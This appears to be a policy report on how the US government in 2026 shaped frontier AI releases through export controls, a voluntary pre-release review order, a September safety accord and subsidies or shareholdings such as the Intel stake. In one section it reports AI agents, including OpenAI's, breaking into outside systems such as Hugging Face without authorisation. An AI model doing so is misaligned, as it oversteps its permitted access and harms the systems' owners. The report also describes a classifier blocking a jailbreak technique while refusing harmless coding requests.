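Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks after the order. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction. The same people said officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic dealt with their security concerns.

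On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose who received it. Fable 5, the safer version, stayed unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and returned worldwide the next day.

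Lutnick's final letter listed three commitments by Anthropic, which the company described in more detail and added to.

| Subject | Commitment in Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's public description | Not specified publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Find and address security risks proactively | A new filter for the reported weakness, and a team to watch for new ones around the clock | How well the safeguards must work to keep the controls off |
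| Information | Tell the government about malicious activity | Prompt notice of serious weaknesses and misuse, and threat reports before publication | Which incidents count |
| Future models | Work with the government on protocols and standards for releases | Early access for officials to test models that advance capabilities relevant to national security | How long testing may last, and whether officials can delay a release |
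| Research | None | Dedicated staff and a "significant" allocation of computing power | How much computing power |

Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The specific terms of the commitments were still undisclosed in mid-July, so outsiders couldn't tell what would count as a breach.

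Anthropic described its list of promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had already worked with the US government on testing models before release for nearly two years, and the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The computing power and the larger role for officials in testing future safeguards look like the main additions, but both are hard to value without the terms.

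### What users gave up

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though its announcement gave no figure. A programmer who asks for help with a faulty login page could get an answer from the weaker model because the question resembles an attack. Users had this problem before the order. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate the model at launch because it refused some of their questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one programming test, ProgramBench,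 the fallback rate was 100 per cent.

### The case for the emergency order

Defenders of the order can argue that the warning was credible because it came from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, and so had little reason to raise a false alarm. Anthropic had also spent months telling the public that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

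If the danger was real, speed mattered because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, and a new regulation would have taken months to write. Officials could not know on the first day whether the technique would unlock anything worse. They restored approved organisations' access to Mythos 5 after two weeks and lifted all remaining controls four days later. Anthropic paid no fine, and its safeguards against the reported technique were stronger by the end.

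This type of control also suited Fable 5 better than earlier limits had suited other software. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the policy failed partly because anyone could copy the programs. Only Anthropic and its cloud partners held copies of Fable 5, so the company could withdraw it within hours.

The order may have prevented very little harm. If other models could do the same things, as Anthropic's tests indicated, attackers could use those instead. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong. That doesn't rule out a dangerous gap in the old safeguards, but Commerce has published no evidence of one. Meanwhile, defenders lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

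### The case that it was a private bargain

Critics say the order was unexplained and won the government concessions it had no legal power to demand. The safeguard fix could explain why Lutnick lifted the controls, but not why he also wanted commitments about releasing models Anthropic had not yet built. Ten days before the letter, the president's executive order had rejected mandatory licensing. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the administration then turned to the fastest and least accountable tool it had.

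Anthropic was poorly placed to resist the order for long. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and investors would worry about a company whose best product the government could switch off. The export order stopped sales of its newest models to every customer at once, whereas the supply-chain designation had mostly threatened its business with the government and defence contractors. Anthropic also had little legal prospect of a quick win in court.

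The terms were also easier to accept. In the Pentagon dispute, officials wanted Anthropic to give up two limits that it regarded as part of its purpose, while in the export control dispute they wanted more testing and information sharing, which it already supported. A company facing a large, immediate loss will settle quickly on terms it can easily accept, whether or not the security concern is sound, so the speed of the settlement is weak evidence for either side.

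Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. But two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. The government also reportedly promised to lift the controls once Anthropic resolved the security concerns, which fits poorly with a plan to punish it.

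The evidence for coercion is stronger than the evidence for revenge. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that skips the executive order's voluntary review, and that the industry now knows this. Whatever Lutnick intended on 12 June, within five weeks his department was using the episode as a warning to other developers.

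The warning also reached foreign customers and damaged their trust. Lawfare reports that Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and says the loss of trust will be hard to repair. If enough foreign customers leave, a similar order in the future will affect fewer of the people it is meant to stop.

### A power to block releases by law

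Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order did not meet this standard. Days earlier, Amodei had similarly proposed a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the settlement, the company asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules would suit Anthropic commercially, since the June order had removed its best models from the market while competitors kept selling theirs.

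Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but doubted that more regulation meant more national security. A slow procedure could leave a dangerous model online while lawyers argued. Aviation law deals with this by allowing the emergency order first and a quick review afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately if it finds an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to challenge that finding before the separate National Transportation Safety Board, which must decide within five days. Under a similar rule for AI, Anthropic could have put its test results before an independent body and had an answer by about 19 June, a week before Lutnick restored any access.

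## Pre-release review and the September 2026 accord

President Trump created the voluntary review scheme on 2 June, ten days before the export order. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may show their strongest models to the government before release, but no law requires them to. In July, Jeffrey Kessler warned that his bureau could restrict the models of developers who skipped the review. Whether companies have a real choice depends on what they expect to happen if they refuse.

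### What the order provides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and choose a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for a decision while still building the model.

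In April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That is why the order concentrates on hacking. The test covers no other danger, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

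The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Officials must protect the company's trade secrets and guard against leaks. The developer and the government choose the partners together. Early access is meant to let defenders, such as hospitals or banks, use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers can use it. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before its public release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

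Under the section's last clause, nothing in the section may be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers decide whether to offer access. Some press accounts nevertheless made the order sound compulsory. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, for instance, reported that it "gives the federal government access" to the most advanced models 30 days before their public release. The 30 days actually precede the models' release to partners, which comes before the public release.

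The clause only stops officials from using this order to demand a licence. They can still use other laws, because a separate provision preserves the powers that agencies already have. Another provision prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. The Commerce Department's export controls on Fable 5 therefore did not breach the order, and Anthropic could not have sued under it.

The order also gave the leading role in testing to the NSA, an intelligence agency. Under earlier agreements, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, could examine major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order only requires officials to consult the institute's director, and it doesn't mention CAISI, the institute's AI testing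 centre. A Commerce spokesperson declined to explain the omission to Axios' *AI+ Government*. OpenAI wanted CAISI to do the testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). A civilian laboratory can publish its methods and results more easily than the NSA, though the NSA probably knows more about hacking.

### The draft Trump refused to sign

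Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, recounts that he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report of three camps in the administration. Sacks wanted few restrictions, Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models such as Mythos, and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured a voluntary first look at new models. The final order largely follows Wiles and Bessent's approach.

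The main change between the two versions was to cut the review from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "the AI industry's latest victory". Developers release new models every few months, so a 90-day review could have used up much of the time a model led its competitors.

Accounts differ on whether the earlier version was compulsory. WIRED wrote that it would have required companies to give access, but Semafor described the 90-day review as voluntary. Tom's Hardware mentions an early unsigned draft that would have been mandatory, so the reports may describe different texts. The version of 21 May was probably voluntary, because WIRED's own sources said officials changed little of substance except the review period, and dropping a legal requirement would have been a major change.

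Companies supported a voluntary scheme partly because they feared a stricter one. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that leading developers were cooperating with the White House and saw a need to avoid "more draconian steps". Officials had by then briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans, so the companies had some idea of what they might face if the talks failed.

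### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and went through it with the main developers at the White House three days later. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but that the administration doesn't plan to publish it. Although the test and its thresholds are classified, Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not, so no secrecy law prevents officials from releasing it.

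Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that the framework covers models that are closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Nolan's source said that officials had clearly defined neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk". A month later the definition was still vague. One person told Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) that the government was in effect relying on companies to recognise when they had made a new frontier model.

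Companies are reportedly supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review them. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log all access in detail, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes this limit to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model. That would seriously disrupt development, because developers use unreleased models to write code and run experiments. It might also improve safety, since an unreleased model can cause harm inside the company that built it. If the limit applies only to the copy that officials examine, the disruption would be small.

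The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. This is a large gap, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so checking it before release is more valuable than checking a model its developer can switch off. A voluntary American scheme also has little influence over the Chinese developers that make many of the strongest open-weight models. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that."

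That explains why the framework would not cover Alibaba or DeepSeek, but not why it leaves out American companies that release open weights. Some of these companies may welcome the exemption because it gives them fewer hurdles than their larger competitors. Others told Nolan that they feared losing customers to competitors that could market their closed models as "government-approved". They also didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

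### How voluntary was the delay to GPT-5.6?

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before the framework was finished. In June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

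OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it announced that customers would need US government clearance before using the model, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", the Miami Herald reported. This arrangement went further than the executive order, which describes the choice of partners as a joint decision.

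The restrictions lasted about two weeks. The White House dropped its objections after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives, and OpenAI announced late on 7 July that it would release the models generally, as Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. The release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement of the limited launch. That is less than half the review period in the executive order, but the market moves quickly, and Meta and SpaceX both released updated models in the same week.

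Officials and the company described the episode differently. A White House official told Axios that the government had not given OpenAI a "green light", because the company didn't need one (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That is legally correct, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait. It could have launched the model on 26 June without breaking any rule that officials had cited.

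OpenAI said at the time that a staggered launch was not its preferred way to release models. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the company's executives also pointed out that the voluntary framework didn't exist yet, and concludes that working with the government in this period "doesn't seem all that voluntary".

The timing supports that conclusion. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, and the dispute was still unresolved. OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 8 June, so a sudden shutdown could have upset investors as well as customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown would have cost OpenAI five times as much as a staggered launch. The company would then have done better to agree if it put the chance of a shutdown above 20 per cent. After what had happened to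 Anthropic, OpenAI could reasonably have put the chance that high even if officials made no threat.

There is also some evidence of real cooperation. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that when the model came out, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and praised the government's technical abilities. Altman had a reason to be polite if he expected to need the same officials' goodwill for his next model. But if the changes fixed serious problems, the delay was useful whatever OpenAI's motives for accepting it. Altman didn't describe the changes in enough detail to judge whether they did.

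The episode is best described as a request backed by a recent example. It is less informative about the finished framework, which at least gives companies a time limit and some idea of what officials want to see.

### The September accord

The executive order deals with what a model can do for an attacker. Over the summer, developers disclosed a different problem. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems without anyone intending it. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had broken into outside systems during safety tests. These incidents, together with calls from AI executives to slow development, led to a White House lunch on 29 September, where Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

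Each company made four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
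2. To give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. To have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. To put an independent committee of the board in charge of oversight, with reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

Banks organise risk management in much the same way, with one group running the controls, others checking them, and a board committee overseeing them all. This arrangement can help when managers ignore a warning. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. Under the accord, an internal team with similar concerns could take them to the board.

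But the commitments cover procedure, and none sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. A developer could write weak controls, follow them and pass its audit. The board committee may also have limited power. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who opposed him could lose their seats.

Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies didn't sign. This matters because both companies develop their own models and run much of the computing that other developers depend on. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Microsoft joined another voluntary pledge, the Paris Call on AI safety, in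 November.

Zuckerberg, rather than the government, proposed, drafted and circulated the accord, according to press accounts that Stan (2026) summarised in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Huang helped win support from other guests at the lunch, and some sources said that administration officials helped shape the text. The companies therefore chose terms they could accept, at a time when the public was alarmed and stricter proposals were circulating, rather than making concessions that Trump had extracted.

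### What "morally binding" means in practice

No regulator can fine a company for breaking the accord, and no court will order compliance. The text mentions later legislation, but Duball notes that President Trump, who would have to sign it, opposes new legislation. The threat to turn the commitments into law is therefore weaker than the wording suggests, at least while he is in office.

Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse the technology. He didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, which normally acts against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had hired an independent auditor could still face a claim of deception or, once it had sold shares to the public, of securities fraud. A company that hired an undemanding auditor would face much less legal risk.

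A group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the group has no statutory authority of its own. It nevertheless told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

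Some of the group's members can punish developers, although the group itself has no such power. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that buy AI, and Michael's department had already shown what it would do to a supplier that refused its terms. A developer might therefore take the group's warnings seriously even without a legal reason to.

Clayton may also let the industry set up its own regulator, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). That authority, a private regulator of American stockbrokers, can fine them and expel them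 from the business because federal law requires most brokers to belong and lets a government commission supervise its rules. An AI body without similar legal backing could only expel a member, which could then keep developing models.

### The December deadlines

The original accord had no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the task force, and that evening the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

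| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team must be, and whether it can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | When the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
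| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, as a committee, to check whether the company is complying | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because by early January anyone can ask the companies whether they have hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will have to explain why. The timetable is also quick for corporate governance, since a large company might take months just to choose an auditor.

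Oddly, however, companies must hire their auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will check. This could help if the auditors advise on the standards, but they would then later assess rules they helped to write. None of the five deadlines is for publishing an audit, so a company could meet them all and still tell the public almost nothing about whether its models are safe.

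The auditors' independence will also be hard to judge, because the companies choose and pay them. Businesses choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to detailed accounting standards, and in the United States a regulator inspects the firms that audit public companies. AI auditing has no settled equivalent yet, so two auditors could examine the same developer and test quite different things.

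### The case for voluntary deals

Speed is a good reason to prefer agreements to legislation. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, and by 9 July officials had tested it and the company had made its changes. Congress could hardly have passed a law in that time. Speaker Johnson described earlier House proposals on AI as "rendered obsolete" by the technology's progress. He has a political reason to excuse inaction, but a statute that fixed a particular test or a threshold of computing power could be out of date within a year.

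A voluntary scheme is easier to adjust. Officials can raise the classified threshold when ordinary models reach it, or drop a test that is no longer informative, without asking Congress or waiting for public comments. They may also learn more, because engineers who are trying to help will explain a model's odd behaviour, whereas a company that expects a penalty may have its lawyers answer questions. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, called the September accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026).

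Voluntary practice can also make later legal requirements easier to introduce. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the June order creates substantial machinery, including the classified tests, though nobody is obliged to use it. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, suggests that this machinery could become the basis for stronger oversight. If Congress later required review, the NSA would already have run the tests on real models and would know which tests were useful.

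### Secrecy, unequal treatment and the missing penalty

Critics with different politics dislike the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for the most important technology in the world, as quoted in Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, made a similar complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to look less capable than it is, but this doesn't justify hiding who reviews a model or how a company can contest a finding.

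Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether officials treat companies equally. Nolan's source said that only a handful of developers were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Smaller laboratories worry that the largest companies are shaping a system that will favour them. Officials could also show favouritism through the choice of trusted partners. A bank or software company with early access to a powerful model gains an advantage over its competitors, and officials could withhold that access from a business they disliked. Tom's Hardware reports that Londoño raised a similar concern about the June order, months before he welcomed the accord.

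Because the scheme has no formal penalty, a determined developer can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if the definition is too narrow or if the review is too short. A more cautious developer doesn't know what the consequences of refusing would be, so it may give officials more than any law would have required. A statute with a known fine and a right of appeal could leave that company with more freedom than a voluntary scheme does.

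The 2023 White House commitments give some idea of what to expect. In July of that year, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had voluntarily agreed, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, protect model weights and publish reports on what their systems could do. Other companies joined later. In 2025, researchers led by Jennifer Wang scored sixteen signatories on the public evidence that they had kept their word. The companies averaged about half of the available points, and scored much lower on protecting weights. Some may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, but outsiders could not tell.

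The September accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who inside a company is responsible, and the companies now have dates to meet, but it is weaker on publication. A little over three months after the 2023 commitments, Biden issued his reporting order under the Defense Production Act, which showed companies that the government was willing to go beyond promises. Trump revoked that order and now presents self-policing as an alternative to new law.

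### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In November Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that voluntary commitments were not enough. The essay proposes a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and testing by outsiders, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block training runs it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei doesn't want a general pause.

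| | Legal force | Government access before release | Main consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | None | None promised | Bad publicity |
| Framework under the June 2026 order | None | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Uncertain, but officials have pointed to export controls |
| September 2026 accord | None | None promised | Bad publicity, and perhaps less goodwill from officials |
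| Amodei's proposal | Statute | Evaluators inside the company | The government could block training |

The waiting period addresses a risk that the June order barely covers. A developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and if the model speeds up the company's own research, the next one may arrive before anyone has understood the first. A review that starts when a model is nearly ready for launch comes too late to prevent this. The wait would be expensive, though, and developers in other countries would not have to follow it.

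Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry, or its largest members, gets the government to write rules that serve its interests. Anthropic could afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a start-up could, and a law that slowed everyone down might protect its lead. It has also benefited commercially from a reputation for safety.

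The objection has some force, but less against this plan than against many others. The proposed duties fall on frontier developers, so whether they hurt small companies depends on where Congress sets the threshold. A rule that covered only companies spending billions on training would exempt nearly every start-up. The power to block training would also apply to Anthropic, which is one of the companies most likely to build a model that worried the government. The big companies already have great influence over the voluntary system. They saw the framework that smaller competitors couldn't read, and one of them drafted the accord. A bill's text, by contrast, is public, so rivals can object to it before it becomes law.

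A stronger argument against a statute is that officials could abuse it. An administration willing to punish Anthropic over a contract might also use a power to block training against companies it disliked. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would partly address this concern by putting oversight in a civilian-led system. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told reporters that AI governance should be somewhere "it can be seen and questioned". OpenAI has backed the bill, according to Rubio-Licht. A civilian agency can still come under political pressure, so developers would also need a quick independent review like the one airlines can request.

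## Subsidies and government shareholdings

Under the voluntary review scheme, a developer gives officials time and access to its models without payment. With a subsidy, the government gives a company cash or something scarcer, such as land with a power supply, in return for what it wants. It can also enforce many of its conditions without going to court, by withholding the next instalment.

### What a company promises in return

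| Benefit | What the company usually has to do | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Build an agreed project by set dates and follow rules on where else it invests | Officials stop paying and may reclaim earlier payments |
| Loan | Spend the money on the agreed project and repay it with interest | The lender can demand early repayment or seize the assets that secure the loan |
| Federal land and power | Pay rent, finance the construction and meet terms on energy and security | The government can end the lease |
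| Shared public computing | Use the machines for approved work, or supply hardware for others to use | The company loses its computing time |
| Government purchase of shares | Give up part of its ownership, and accept any duties the contract adds | Nothing, unless the contract contains such duties |

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $52 billion for the American chip industry. A company that took a manufacturing grant had to promise not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and the Commerce Department could reclaim the whole grant if it broke that promise. The department paid grants in instalments as companies reached construction and production targets, so a company with half-built factories had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the department.

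Loans can give officials a second chance to bargain. In 2025 the Energy Department renegotiated a loan of about $2.3 billion to the mining company Lithium Americas before paying the first instalment, and obtained rights to 5 per cent of the company and 5 per cent of its main mining venture. AI companies mostly benefit from such loans indirectly. That November the department lent $1 billion to Constellation, the owner of Three Mile Island, to restart a reactor there. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's electricity, but it was not the borrower, so the loan gave officials no leverage over it.

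The government loses most of its leverage from a grant once it has paid the last instalment, though it can still reclaim money if the company breaks a lasting condition such as the ten-year promise on China. A lease on federal land gives the government more leverage over time, because a tenant can't move a data centre that cost tens of billions of dollars. Providing public computing gives the government the least leverage over large developers. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that began in 2024, offers academics time on government and donated machines. Nvidia and Microsoft are donors and would lose little by leaving.

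### How Intel's grants became shares

By August 2025, the American chipmaker Intel had received $2.2 billion of about $7.8 billion in promised CHIPS Act grants, Fortune (2025) reported. Intel also expected about $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. President Trump had recently called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. On 22 August, Intel agreed to give the Commerce Department shares in return for the remaining grants and the Secure Enclave money, on terms set out in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors.

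| Source of the money | Amount | Shares issued | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid CHIPS Act grant | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

The shares amounted to 9.9 per cent of Intel. The company's stock closed at $24.80 that day, so the government received shares worth about $10.7 billion for $8.9 billion it had already promised to pay.

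In return, the department agreed to pay Intel the rest of the grant as soon as it lawfully could, and to treat Intel's duties under the grant agreement as discharged as far as the law allowed. BetaNews' *US government to acquire nearly 10 percent stake in Intel* adds that the deal removed the terms that let the government reclaim earlier payments or share in Intel's profits. Officials therefore gave up most of their rules about what Intel had to build and took a stake in its future value instead.

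The Secure Enclave shares went into escrow, where a third party holds them until the government makes each payment. If the government fails to make a payment, for whatever reason, it still gets half of the corresponding shares for nothing. If it had paid nothing at all, it would have received about 79 million shares.

The government also received warrants, which are rights to buy another 240.5 million shares at a fixed price of $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which runs its factories, falls below 51 per cent within five years. At a share price of $55, roughly that of early November 2026, the government would gain about $8.4 billion by using them, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. The warrants probably affect Intel's decisions more than the government's shares do, because they make selling the factories very expensive.

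The shares carry votes, though some early reports called them non-voting. The department must normally vote as Intel's board recommends. It can vote freely only on proposals that would breach the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply, or damage Intel's relationship with the government. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or other governance or information rights.

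### The stake since August 2025

The government's Intel stake was worth about $36 billion in late April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, values it at $61 billion at the record close of 22 June and about $24 billion in early November. The November value is still 2.7 times what the government paid. Officials have been free to sell since late August 2026, but only through broad public offerings. A large sale would probably push the price down.

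Fortune (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said before the deal that the government did not intend to meddle in Intel's business. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Patterson and Mallaby cite a *New York Times* account that he called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to urge them to consider Intel as a chip supplier. He was putting pressure on Intel's potential customers, who had reason to listen because his department also controls export licences, regardless of any stake in Intel.

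Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued over the deal on 5 March 2026. He accused Tan and the board of giving in to "extortionary" threats and handing the government $11 billion in stock for no meaningful return, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026). In April the Commerce Department moved the case from a Delaware state court to a federal one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

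Documents from the case that became public in November indicate that Commerce told Intel the deal was not a negotiation, according to Stan's *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (2026) and TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Stan gives the date of the next hearing as 10 December. The documents are good evidence of pressure, but Intel's directors may still have been right to accept. Refusing would have put almost $9 billion at risk and further angered a president who already wanted their chief executive gone.

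The legal authority for the deal is also uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* notes that earlier governments used the CHIPS Act and similar laws to make grants and loans without taking ownership stakes, and calls the move to shareholding "potentially illegal". Intel warned investors that a court or Congress might later void the transaction.

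### Proposals for a public stake in AI developers

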